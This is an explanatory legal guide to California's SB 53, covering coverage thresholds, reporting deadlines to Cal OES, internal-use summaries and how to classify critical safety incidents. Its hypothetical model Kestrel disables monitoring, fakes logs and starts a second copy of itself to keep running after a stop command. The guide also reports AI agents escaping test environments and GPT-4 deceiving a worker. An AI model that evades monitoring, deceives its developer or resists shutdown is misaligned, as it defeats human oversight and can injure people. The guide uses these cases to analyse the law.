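# California SB 53: deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents and internal-use risk summaries

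## What SB 53 is and whom it covers

Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the companies that train these models to publish some documents about them and to send others confidentially to the state.

SB 53 sets deadlines for three duties. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. The term covers four kinds of serious event, including loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send Cal OES a summary of their assessments of catastrophic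 risk from internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) placed these duties in a new chapter of the Business and Professions Code, sections 22757.10 to 22757.16. The bill also added whistleblower protections to the Labor Code and set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute. The new chapter regulates developers through disclosure. It does not require a licence to train or release a model, or give the state power to shut one down.

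### How the law came about

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate large AI developers. His first bill, SB 1047, passed the Assembly on 28 August 2024 and the Senate a day later (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), it would have required the largest developers to submit to outside safety audits and build a "kill switch", and would have clarified their legal liability for harm. The law firm ZwillGen says the bill also included safety procedures before training, penalties tied to the cost of computing, and a 72-hour window for reporting safety incidents. Several of the largest AI developers opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it.

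In his veto statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom asked for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened experts in the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The Governor of California (2025) announced their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on 17 June 2025. The report adopted the principle "trust but verify". Under this principle, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them because they hold most of the technical expertise, and public bodies check the claims.

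Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). In July he rebuilt it around the working group's recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). According to a legislative analysis prepared for the California Legislature, Assembly amendments of 5 September gave the Act its final form, in which incident reports go to Cal OES. Staff of the California Assembly called the result "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor, SB 1047. The reporting window, for example, went from 72 hours in SB 1047 to 15 days in SB 53.

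That deadline may not last. In the summer of 2026 it emerged that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their testing environments and attacked outside companies, and in September Newsom ordered state agencies to propose changes to the law. His office summarised their proposals on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include wider incident reporting, mandatory outside testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* (2026), reports that the plan would cut the deadline for most reports from 15 days to two and require developers to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. None of this was law when he wrote, and the Legislature was due back on 7 December 2026. Until lawmakers change the law, the 2025 definitions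 and deadlines apply.

### The compute test

The Act covers a company based on how much computing power it uses to train a model. Its heavier duties also depend on the company's revenue.

A "frontier model" must be a foundation model, which the Legislature defines as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however much computing is used to train it. The model's training must also have taken more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one addition or one multiplication. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 of them, and ten thousand such chips running together nonstop would need about 116 days.

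The total covers more than the first long training run. Developers usually go on to fine-tune a model (train it further on narrower data) and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Under subdivision (i) of section 22757.11 all of this counts, along with any "other material modifications". Suppose a developer spends:

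- 7 × 10^25 operations on the original training run,
- 2 × 10^25 on fine-tuning,
- 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning.

The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model, although no single stage came near the threshold. If the developer had stopped after fine-tuning, the total would have been 9 × 10^25 and the Act would not have covered the model. One more round of reinforcement learning can therefore push a model over the threshold months after its first training run, so a developer that keeps improving an old model needs to keep a running total of the compute used on it.

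The Act leaves some questions about counting computing power unresolved. It does not specify whether to count computing spent on abandoned experiments, or on running one model to generate training data for another. It also does not clearly address a company that builds on another company's model. For example, if a developer trains and publishes a model using 9 × 10^25 operations and a second firm adds 2 × 10^25, the finished model totals 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the Act's threshold of 10^26. But a "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing to train the model, and the second firm used only 2 × 10^25 operations. The more natural reading leaves the second firm outside the Act, though the point is not settled.

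The word "intends" also affects when a company becomes a frontier developer. The term covers a person who has trained a frontier model or *initiated* the training of one. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^26 operations therefore becomes a frontier developer as soon as the run starts, when it has used almost none of that computing power.

Few companies meet the test. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported in October that outside analysts put only a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to cross it soon. The Chinese company DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, even though tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that they were far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* also says the Act covers only a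 handful of companies.

These are estimates, and outsiders have little else to go on. The transparency report that a frontier developer must publish with each new model has to list the model's languages, its intended uses and several other things, but not the amount of computing used to train it. Someone who wants to know whether a company should have filed a report may have to start with a third party's estimate of that amount. The California Department of Technology's review of the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, due by 1 January 2027 and every year after, may help, because it must consider whether outsiders could verify that a developer meets the definitions.

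### The revenue test

As enacted, SB 53 defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. An earlier analysis for the California Assembly describes a $100 million threshold, which a committee added to spare smaller startups.

A developer's affiliates are the people and companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it, whether directly or through intermediaries. For example, an AI laboratory that earned $120 million in 2025 is far below the $500 million threshold on its own. But if its parent company earned $350 million and a sister company under the same parent earned $60 million, the group total is $530 million, and the laboratory counts as a large frontier developer in 2026. The revenue of an investor without control is not counted.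 However, the chapter does not define "control", so a company with one dominant minority shareholder may need a lawyer's opinion on whether that shareholder's revenue counts.

A company's status depends on its revenue in the preceding calendar year. A startup with revenue of 300 million dollars in 2025 and 900 million in 2026 is not a large frontier developer in 2026, even after its sales pass the threshold. It becomes one on 1 January 2027. A company whose revenue falls from 600 million to 400 million over the same two years keeps its status through 2026 and loses it on 1 January 2027. Companies whose financial year differs from the calendar year have to recompute their revenue by calendar year.

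Both classes of developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic transparency reports. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how they manage catastrophic risk, and send Cal OES the internal-use risk summaries. Only large frontier developers face civil penalties under section 22757.15, of up to $1 million per violation, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident faces no fine under that section.

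Neither test depends on where a company has its offices. Wiblin points out that California's rules can, within limits, bind companies that merely do business in the state. The Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body, or where federal law preempts it.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The third definition concerns events. It determines what a large developer has to assess and summarise, and it feeds into two of the four kinds of critical safety incident. Under section 22757.11(c), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on a certain scale: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single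 incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would, if a human did it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evades the control of its developer or its user.

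Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve both harm on a large enough scale and one of the listed kinds of conduct by a frontier model. Newspaper summaries tend to miss this. CalMatters, for instance, listed 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, and a billion dollars of theft or damage as if any one of them were enough. A factory explosion that kills 60 people doesn't qualify unless a frontier model contributed to it through the listed conduct. Cases that involve the conduct but too little harm are more common. If an unsupervised model breaks into a company and steals data worth $40 million, the event bears on catastrophic risk only if it reveals a foreseeable path to far greater harm.

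An incident with exactly 50 victims falls short of the threshold, but one with 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries meets it, because deaths and serious injuries are counted together. Losses from unrelated attacks are not combined, so two attacks that each destroy 600 million dollars of property do not count as one that destroys 1.2 billion. Property includes intangible property, so stolen software or data can count, but section 22757.16 excludes any loss in the value of equity. If a break-in causes 200 million dollars of damage to a company's systems and its shares then lose five billion in value, only the 200 million counts under the Act.

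The definition has three exclusions. The first is information that a model outputs if the same information is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. A rival's chatbot does not count as such a source. The second is lawful activity of the federal government. The third is harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

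Two California codes define catastrophic risk. Filings with Cal OES follow the definition in the Business and Professions Code. The whistleblower chapter, in section 1107 of the Labor Code, uses nearly the same wording but covers any foundation model, not only frontier models.

### Cal OES and the three clocks

Cal OES, a state agency, coordinates California's response to disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center carries out Cal OES's duties under the Act and hosts the filing portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to the portal and lists the two kinds of filing it takes, incident reports and internal-use summaries. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* reports that the portal was late, and that in early 2026 Cal OES had not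 yet released its official system and offered contact details in the meantime.

The 15-day report goes to Cal OES, but under section 22757.13(c) the 24-hour disclosure goes to whichever authority suits the incident. Summaries of the law often blur this difference. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), for example, describes a report to Cal OES within 15 days, "or within 24 hours" for death or serious injury. The 24-hour requirement applies when there is an imminent *risk* of death or serious physical injury, before anyone has come to harm.

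| Duty | Who must act | Trigger | Time allowed | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report, 22757.13(c)(1) | Every frontier developer | Discovery of a critical safety incident pertaining to one of its frontier models | 15 days from discovery | Cal OES |
| Imminent-danger disclosure, 22757.13(c)(2) | Every frontier developer | Discovery that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An authority appropriate to the incident, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction |
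| Internal-use summary, 22757.12(d) | Large frontier developers only | The developer has assessed the catastrophic risk that comes from using its own frontier models inside the company | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives Cal OES in writing | Cal OES |

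## Which duties apply before a model is released

Four duties under SB 53 can apply to a developer before it releases a model. It must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, report critical safety incidents, send summaries of internal-use risk to Cal OES, and refrain from materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum describes SB 53, in contrast with the vetoed SB 1047, as focused on obligations at the deployment stage, which is true of the transparency report but not of these four duties.

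The example of an invented company, Larkspur, and its model, Kestrel, shows when each duty begins. Larkspur earned $900 million last year and has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. On 1 March it starts a training run that will use 4 × 10^26 operations over 120 days at a steady rate, so Kestrel reaches 10^26 after 30 days. Staff start using Kestrel in July, an outside firm tests it in August, and Larkspur releases it in October.

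### Training below the threshold

Larkspur becomes a large frontier developer on 1 March, since starting the run is enough and its revenue is over the limit. Kestrel is not yet a frontier model, because the enacted text defines one as a foundation model that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). CounselStack, a legal website, had the same wording in its 11 May 2026 copy of the code.

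Larkspur is a large frontier developer for 30 days before it has a frontier model. Section 22757.12(a) requires it to publish a framework and gives no grace period, so the safe course is to have the framework online when the run starts, even though it will have no frontier model to apply to until the end of March.

The duty to report incidents does not yet apply, because it covers only incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and Kestrel is not yet a frontier model. If thieves copied Kestrel's half-trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts) on 20 March and used them in an attack that injured someone, Larkspur would not have to report it. Section 22757.13(c)(4) encourages but does not require reports about foundation models that are not frontier models. Larkspur owes no internal-use summary either, since that duty also covers only frontier models. The ban on false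 statements applies to Larkspur from the first day, because it covers what a frontier developer says about "its management of catastrophic risk", and catastrophic risk includes risk from developing a frontier model.

A court could instead conclude that Kestrel was a frontier model from 1 March. The definition of a frontier developer refers to initiating the training of "a frontier model", which suggests that a model can be one before the computing is done, and courts are meant to construe the Act liberally. The words "was trained using" support the opposite conclusion and are clearer, but a company whose weights had been stolen would be taking a risk if it relied on them and did not report the theft.

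If Larkspur abandoned the training run at 6 × 10^25 operations, it would neither have used the required computing power nor intend to use it, so it would seem to no longer be a frontier developer. There is also no 30-day gap when a company builds on its own earlier frontier model. If Larkspur later fine-tunes Kestrel with another 10^24 operations, the total is 4.01 × 10^26, and the new version is a frontier model from the first step of fine-tuning.

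California may not know that a company is developing or using a frontier model before its release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that SB 53 has no register of developers. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, requires large frontier developers to file a statement with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and to renew it every two years. The nearest equivalent in California is a company publishing a new framework on its website.

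### Above the threshold, inside the laboratory

Kestrel becomes a frontier model on 31 March, when its training passes 10^26 operations, although training continues until the end of June. Larkspur's framework now applies to Kestrel and must describe, among other things, how the company tests for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what mitigations it applies, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. Larkspur must also follow the framework. If it promises to keep the weights on an isolated network and then copies them to an ordinary server, it risks a civil penalty even if it never releases Kestrel.

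The duty to report incidents applies from the same moment. Section 22757.13 does not limit the duty to released models, although one of the Legislature's findings mentions monitoring the "post-deployment impacts" of AI, which might suggest such a limit. The section also requires the reporting form to cover whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. If Kestrel disables a monitoring program in May and hides the fact, Larkspur has to decide whether that is a critical safety incident. If it is, Larkspur must report it within 15 days of discovering it.

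Larkspur does not owe a transparency report, because no third party has the model. Whether it owes an internal-use summary for these three months depends on the meaning of a phrase the Act doesn't define.

### What counts as internal use

Section 22757.12(d) requires summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of a large developer's frontier models. Cal OES quotes the clause on its portal page but does not explain the phrase, and the Act does not clearly assign anyone to define it. The Act expressly lets Cal OES adopt regulations only about federal standards that could replace California's incident reporting. The Department of Technology's annual review covers only the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer.

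On a narrow reading, internal use means staff using a finished or nearly finished model. The Carnegie Endowment takes roughly this view when it explains the framework's rules on internal deployment as a response to risks from models that only employees use. Kwon and Casper define "internal deployment", which is their term and not the Act's, as a system performing tasks and generating value inside the organisation that made it, and they distinguish it from development, when the company is still building the tool. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a chapter on European Union law, similarly defines it as a provider developing a model and making it available for use within its own organisation.

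The best textual support for the narrow reading is the definition of catastrophic risk, which lists a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model as separate activities. If "use" covered training and testing, "development" would have little left to cover. On this reading, Larkspur does not have to submit a summary until staff begin working with Kestrel in July.

A broad reading of "internal use" covers every time the company runs the model, including training runs and safety tests. Supporters of this reading can point out that the Legislature expressly excluded development and evaluation from the definition of "deploy" but wrote no such exception for internal use. The EU's AI Act, by comparison, expressly excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service.

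The legislative history also supports the broad reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing on 11 September, justifies the summaries on the ground that "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment". It also quotes the working group's call for oversight of "internal testing and safety controls". California courts can consult such analyses when a statute is ambiguous, though this one does not define the phrase either.

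The hardest cases are those that the two readings may classify differently. Suppose that in May, while Kestrel is still being trained, Larkspur has a saved copy of it write practice problems for the next stage of training, or lets Kestrel agents run experiments overnight without instructions from employees. Taken literally, a test based on whether *employees* use the model would not cover this. Kwon and Casper's definition probably would, since the company relies on the model's work. The difference matters because, as Kwon and Casper note, companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems change code or launch training runs.

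The list of separate activities makes it hard to call an ordinary training run "use". A model that does real work is much easier to describe as in use, whether or not its training has finished. Safety tests are the most doubtful category, and an important one, because the AI agents that attacked outside companies in 2026 had broken out of testing environments. A developer that wants to avoid the dispute can define "use" in its framework, which must already cover risk from internal use, and include serious findings from training and tests in its summaries. The summaries are confidential, so including too much has little downside for the developer.

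### When internal use becomes extensive

The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and mitigations when it makes a "decision to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". Section 22757.12(a)(4) therefore calls for a review before extensive internal use as well as before release. The clause on summaries does not contain the word "extensively". If three engineers try Kestrel for a week in July and Larkspur assesses the catastrophic risk of that use, the assessment belongs in the next summary, although such light use would probably not require a review under (a)(4).

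The Act does not define "extensively" either. Kwon and Casper list several possible measures, such as the duration or volume of use, the degree of integration with other systems, and how far the company relies on the output. Use can be extensive by one measure but not by another. If 3,000 employees use Kestrel to draft emails, the use is extensive by headcount, but if five engineers let it rewrite the company's training code, the use is extensive by reliance, which is more dangerous.

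Staff can drift from experimenting with a model to depending on it, and Kwon and Casper observe that no clear moment may mark the change, so there may also be no "decision" to review. A large developer can address this by setting a trigger in its framework, such as more than 50 regular users or any permission to alter training code. Once it publishes the trigger, it must follow it.

Changes to the model raise a similar problem. The framework must explain how the company decides that it has modified a model enough to require new disclosures, but those disclosures are transparency reports, which are due only on deployment. Larkspur could retrain Kestrel on its own codebase every night in July and August and connect it to new tools without having to publish a transparency report. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and changes daily through February. By March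 its capabilities may be substantially different, and the state will learn this from the next periodic summary, if the summary mentions it.

### Lending the model to an outside evaluator

In August Larkspur gives a specialist firm access to Kestrel to test whether the model helps with cyberattacks. This does not count as deployment under section 22757.11(e), so Larkspur does not have to publish a transparency report. The section defines deploying a frontier model as letting a third party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software, but excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

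The exception depends on the purpose of the access, not the number of recipients. If Larkspur gives Kestrel to a single bank to process insurance claims, that is deployment, even if the bank sends back comments on its performance. A contractor who fine-tunes Kestrel for Larkspur is helping to develop it, so the exception applies. An "early access" programme is harder to classify, because customers do ordinary work with the model while the company collects data on how it behaves. The company would have to show that evaluation was the main reason for giving access, and calling the programme a test would not be enough.

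The Act does not define "third party", so it is unclear how the term applies within a corporate group. Suppose the products team at Larkspur's parent company starts using Kestrel. If the parent is a third party, Larkspur has deployed the model and must publish a transparency report. If it is not, the use is presumably internal and belongs in the confidential summaries. The definition of "affiliate" does not answer the question, because the Act uses that word only to add up revenue.

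The outside firm's testing is hard to describe as *internal* use, so the summaries may not have to cover it either. Larkspur must still protect the weights as it promised in its framework and report any critical safety incident on the evaluator's computers, since the reporting duty covers incidents pertaining to its models wherever they run.

The evaluator has no duty to report unless it is also a frontier developer. It may report an incident to Cal OES as a member of the public, but its staff lack the Act's whistleblower protections, which cover only a developer's own employees with responsibility for critical-safety risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a clause in an earlier draft that would have prohibited contracts that prevent outside risk assessors from giving information to the Attorney General.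 The committee's September analysis lists removing contractors from the whistleblower protections among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns.

### Release

Larkspur starts selling access to Kestrel in October and must publish a transparency report no later than the release. Every frontier developer's report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. As a large developer, Larkspur must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, say how far outside evaluators took part, and describe the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model. The required contents do not include how long staff had been using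 Kestrel.

The table sets out the position for Larkspur as a large frontier developer.

| Stage | Framework | Transparency report | Incident report | Internal-use summary | Ban on false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, up to 10^26 operations | Publish it; no frontier model for it to cover yet | No | Voluntary | No | Yes |
| Above 10^26, inside the laboratory | Yes | No | Yes | Only if training, tests or work done by the model count as internal use | Yes |
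| Staff use the model | Yes, with a review before extensive use | No | Yes | Yes, for any assessment of the resulting catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Outside evaluator tests it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes for continuing staff use; probably not for the evaluator's use | Yes |
| Release | Yes, with a review before release | Yes, by the time of release | Yes | Yes, while staff use continues | Yes |

Smaller frontier developers are exempt from the framework and summary duties, and they publish a short form of the transparency report. The other two duties apply to them at the same stages as to large developers.

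### No notice when a model crosses a danger threshold

Suppose tests in June show that Kestrel can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon, which exceeds a threshold in Larkspur's framework. SB 53 does not require Larkspur to notify the state. Reaching a dangerous capability is not, in itself, one of the four kinds of critical safety incident, so neither the 15-day nor the 24-hour reporting deadline applies.

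The Legislature considered such a notice. The amendments in the committee's July analysis would have added a fifth kind of critical safety incident: reaching for the first time a dangerous-capability or catastrophic-risk threshold that the developer had set for itself. Developers would have had to report this within 15 days to the Attorney General, who was the recipient at that stage of the bill. According to the analysis, the bill's author had agreed to this. The same draft would have required developers to publish their assessments of risk from internal use, and to state in the transparency report whether a model had reached a threshold.

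By 5 September, lawmakers had removed the fifth kind of incident and replaced the published assessments with confidential summaries to Cal OES. The September analysis does not mention the deleted notice by name. The closest concession it lists is that lawmakers had narrowed certain kinds of incident to events that actually result in harm.

The state might still learn of Kestrel's new ability, most likely through the summary. If Larkspur assesses whether staff can safely use a model with that ability, it must include the assessment in its next summary, which may be three months away or longer. On the narrow reading of internal use, however, Larkspur does not have to include a test result that has no bearing on staff use.

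The Act requires Larkspur to publish how it defines its thresholds, so the state can know what they are without knowing when a model crosses one. A public authority could learn of a crossing sooner if Larkspur's framework promises to notify it, because the duty to comply with the framework makes that promise enforceable. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues include the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements the law.

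An employee could also report to the Attorney General. The Act protects employees who work on critical-safety risks and make such a report if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Not disclosing that a model has crossed a threshold does not by itself violate the Act, so the employee would probably have to rely on the danger to the public.

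Larkspur does not have to announce the test result in the meantime, but the ban on false statements bars it from claiming after June that none of its models has reached the company's biological threshold. The same claim made in May, in good faith and on reasonable grounds, would be protected. A post that praised Kestrel's safety but left out the June result could still count as misleading.

If none of these routes works, Larkspur must summarise the risk assessments and their results in its October transparency report, four months after the test. If it only ever used Kestrel internally, it would not have to publish that report.

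## Deciding whether an event is a critical safety incident

The 15-day deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so a developer such as Larkspur has to classify an event before it knows whether it owes the state a report. Section 22757.11(d) lists four kinds:

- theft of a frontier model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
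- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's deception of its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

An event needs to fit only one of these kinds. Deception is the only kind that can count when no harm has occurred. The reporting form must include the reasons the incident qualifies, so a developer must match the facts to the elements of at least one kind.

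### Theft of weights, or tampering with them

The developer has to establish that:

- the weights belonged to a frontier model;
- someone gained access to them, changed them or copied them out;
- that person had no authorisation;
- someone died or suffered a bodily injury;
- the death or injury resulted from the access, change or copying.

Stealing customers' chat records or the company's source code does not involve access to the model's weights, and neither does persuading the model to ignore its rules through the ordinary chat window. Copying the weights without permission counts as unauthorised access whether an employee or an outside hacker does it. If a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, the download is authorised, so a later injury would have to fit one of the other kinds of critical safety incident.

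The injury need not be serious. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to "serious injury" and the 24-hour duty to "serious physical injury," but this provision requires only "bodily injury," so a broken wrist is enough. Causation is harder to judge because the Act does not specify how direct the link between the theft and the injury must be. If the thieves could have done the same damage with a free model, the developer might argue that the injury did not result from the theft.

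Suppose a contractor copies Kestrel's weights in August and sells them. The buyers retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, then use it to break into a chemical plant's control system, where a valve opens and a worker is burned. Larkspur must report the incident. If the plant's engineers notice the intrusion and close the valve in time, the event does not meet the test, even if the shutdown costs the plant $30 million. A theft with no known use of the weights does not meet it either.

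A theft can become reportable months later. If the buyers first injure someone in December, the August theft becomes a critical safety incident then. Larkspur may struggle to find out, because the stolen copy runs on someone else's computers. It would need to keep its investigation open and look into attacks that appear to involve Kestrel.

Supporters of regulation criticised the injury requirement as soon as the bill passed. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the SF Public Press that anyone with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, said that the theft itself should alarm the authorities because it leads to the injuries. New York's RAISE bill, as it stood in September 2025, covered theft that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm",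 whether or not anyone was hurt.

### Harm from a catastrophic risk

For this kind, the developer has to establish that:

- the event involved a frontier model doing one of the three things in the definition of catastrophic risk (expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or listed crime, or evading control);
- there was a foreseeable and material risk that the model would contribute to harm on the scale in that definition;
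- the risk materialised;
- harm resulted.

The last two elements have two possible readings. On the narrow reading, the harm itself must exceed the definition's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. On the broad reading, any harm is enough if it came from events that could foreseeably have caused harm above that threshold.

The narrow reading follows from the definition of a catastrophic risk, which is a risk of harm on that scale. Such a risk materialises when the harm happens. In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also said that under the threshold "only the most dire situations are captured".

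The changes to loss of control support the same conclusion. An earlier draft covered loss of control that damaged property, but lawmakers removed the reference to property damage. Evading control is one of the three things listed in the definition of catastrophic risk, so the broad reading would still make some of that damage reportable under a different heading.

Defenders of the broad reading can answer that only the most dangerous of those events would return, since mass harm must have been foreseeable. They can also point out that the word "harm" has no minimum attached. If a risk materialises only when the losses pass the threshold, the words "harm resulting from" add nothing. The purpose of the reports also supports the broad reading. According to the committee's September analysis, reporting should let the state identify and mitigate potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes".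 A report that is due only after the catastrophe cannot do that, although the state could still learn from it that an AI model was involved.

The two readings lead to different answers when the losses are large but not catastrophic. Suppose a criminal gang gives Kestrel a list of payment companies to attack and lets it work unsupervised for a week. Larkspur had identified this kind of attack in its risk assessment as a possible billion-dollar event.

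- If Kestrel destroys data and equipment worth $1.4 billion, Larkspur must report on either reading.
- If it destroys $300 million worth, Larkspur must report only on the broad reading.
- If the gang's own hackers direct every step and use Kestrel only to write pieces of code, the event fails on both readings even at $1.4 billion, because the cyberattack had meaningful human oversight.

The narrow reading fits the words a little better, but courts don't have to adopt it, and the Act calls for liberal construction. A large developer that relies on the narrow reading risks a penalty of up to $1 million. Following the broad reading means filing an extra confidential report, so it is the safer choice when the losses qualify only under that reading.

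Some frightening events are not critical safety incidents under either reading. The committee's July and September analyses both give "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of a critical incident that a developer would have to report to law enforcement. But if the police seize the weapon before it harms anyone, the event does not fit the wording of the definition, which requires harm. A court could use the example to resolve an ambiguity in the Act, but it would struggle to justify ignoring the word "harm". A developer would still have strong reasons to call the police.

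### Loss of control

For loss of control, the developer has to establish that:

- someone lost control of a frontier model;
- a person died or suffered a bodily injury;
- the loss of control caused the death or injury.

The Act does not define loss of control. The committee's September analysis, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report*, uses the phrase for models that behave harmfully while no human overseer directly controls them. That description is too broad to use as a test on its own, because companies routinely let AI agents work for hours without direct control, and every injury such an agent caused would count.

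A more workable test is whether the model went past a limit that its developer or user had set, or kept going after someone tried to stop it. The September analysis supports this kind of distinction because it treats false output as a reliability problem, separate from loss of control. If Kestrel tells a nurse the wrong dose of a drug and the patient falls ill, the model has made a mistake, but nobody has lost control of it.

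It doesn't seem to matter who loses control. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions evading the control of the "developer or user", while the clause on loss of control mentions neither. If a hospital that has bought access to Kestrel cannot stop it and a patient is hurt, it is safer to assume that Larkspur has an incident to report. There is also no exception for tests, so an injury during a safety evaluation counts if loss of control caused it.

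Suppose Larkspur lets Kestrel run robot arms in a laboratory overnight. A technician sends the stop command, but Kestrel has started a second copy of its program on another machine, and that copy keeps the arms moving. One arm breaks the technician's wrist, so Larkspur must report the incident. If the arms had instead smashed $2 million worth of equipment without injuring anyone, the event would have fallen just short of the definition of a critical safety incident.

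The Act does not settle whether a chatbot conversation that ends in a suicide is a critical safety incident. Senator Wiener said at the hearing on 11 September that such cases "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill" (CalMatters, transcript of *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). One death is far below the scale of a catastrophic risk, so in most cases only loss of control could apply. If the chatbot encouraged a user to die although its developer had trained it not to, a lawyer could argue that the developer had lost control of it. A company would probably reply that a model can respond badly without anyone losing control of it.

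### Deception of the developer

Deception is the one kind of incident that a developer may have to report when nothing has visibly gone wrong. The developer has to establish that the model:

- used deceptive techniques;
- used them against its own developer;
- did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
- did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour;
- did so in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

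#### Deceptive techniques against the developer

The Act doesn't define "deceptive techniques". Larkspur can compare what Kestrel did with what it reported, and look for false log entries, hidden files or disguised commands, without settling whether Kestrel has intentions in the human sense. It can also read the reasoning that Kestrel, like many models, writes out while working through a task, though this text may leave out important details.

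If Kestrel switches off a monitoring program because it slows a job down, and reports doing so, it has subverted monitoring without deceiving anyone. The event therefore fails this test, even if it is worrying. If Kestrel instead hides the shutdown by faking the log to show the program still running, the test's first three elements are present.

The words "to subvert" describe an aim, so an attempt that the company catches in time can probably count as an incident. The text also does not require the model to act on its own initiative. If a user tells Kestrel to write its answers in code so that Larkspur's filters miss them, the model is arguably using a deceptive technique against its developer. Whether Larkspur must report that will usually depend on how much risk it reveals.

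The deception must be aimed at the developer. If a bank uses Kestrel and the model hides transactions from the bank's auditors, it has deceived a customer, not the developer. Deceiving an outside evaluator that runs Kestrel under its own monitoring may not count either, unless that monitoring is also Larkspur's.

The committee's September analysis describes four well-known cases of troubling behaviour in tests. None of them would clearly meet the definition, and for different reasons:

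| Case in the September analysis | Why it probably fails |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, an OpenAI model, told a hired worker that it was a person with poor eyesight, so that the worker would help with a puzzle that blocks bots | It deceived the worker and not OpenAI |
| Models that were losing at chess tried to hack the opposing program | They attacked an opponent in a game, not their developers' controls |
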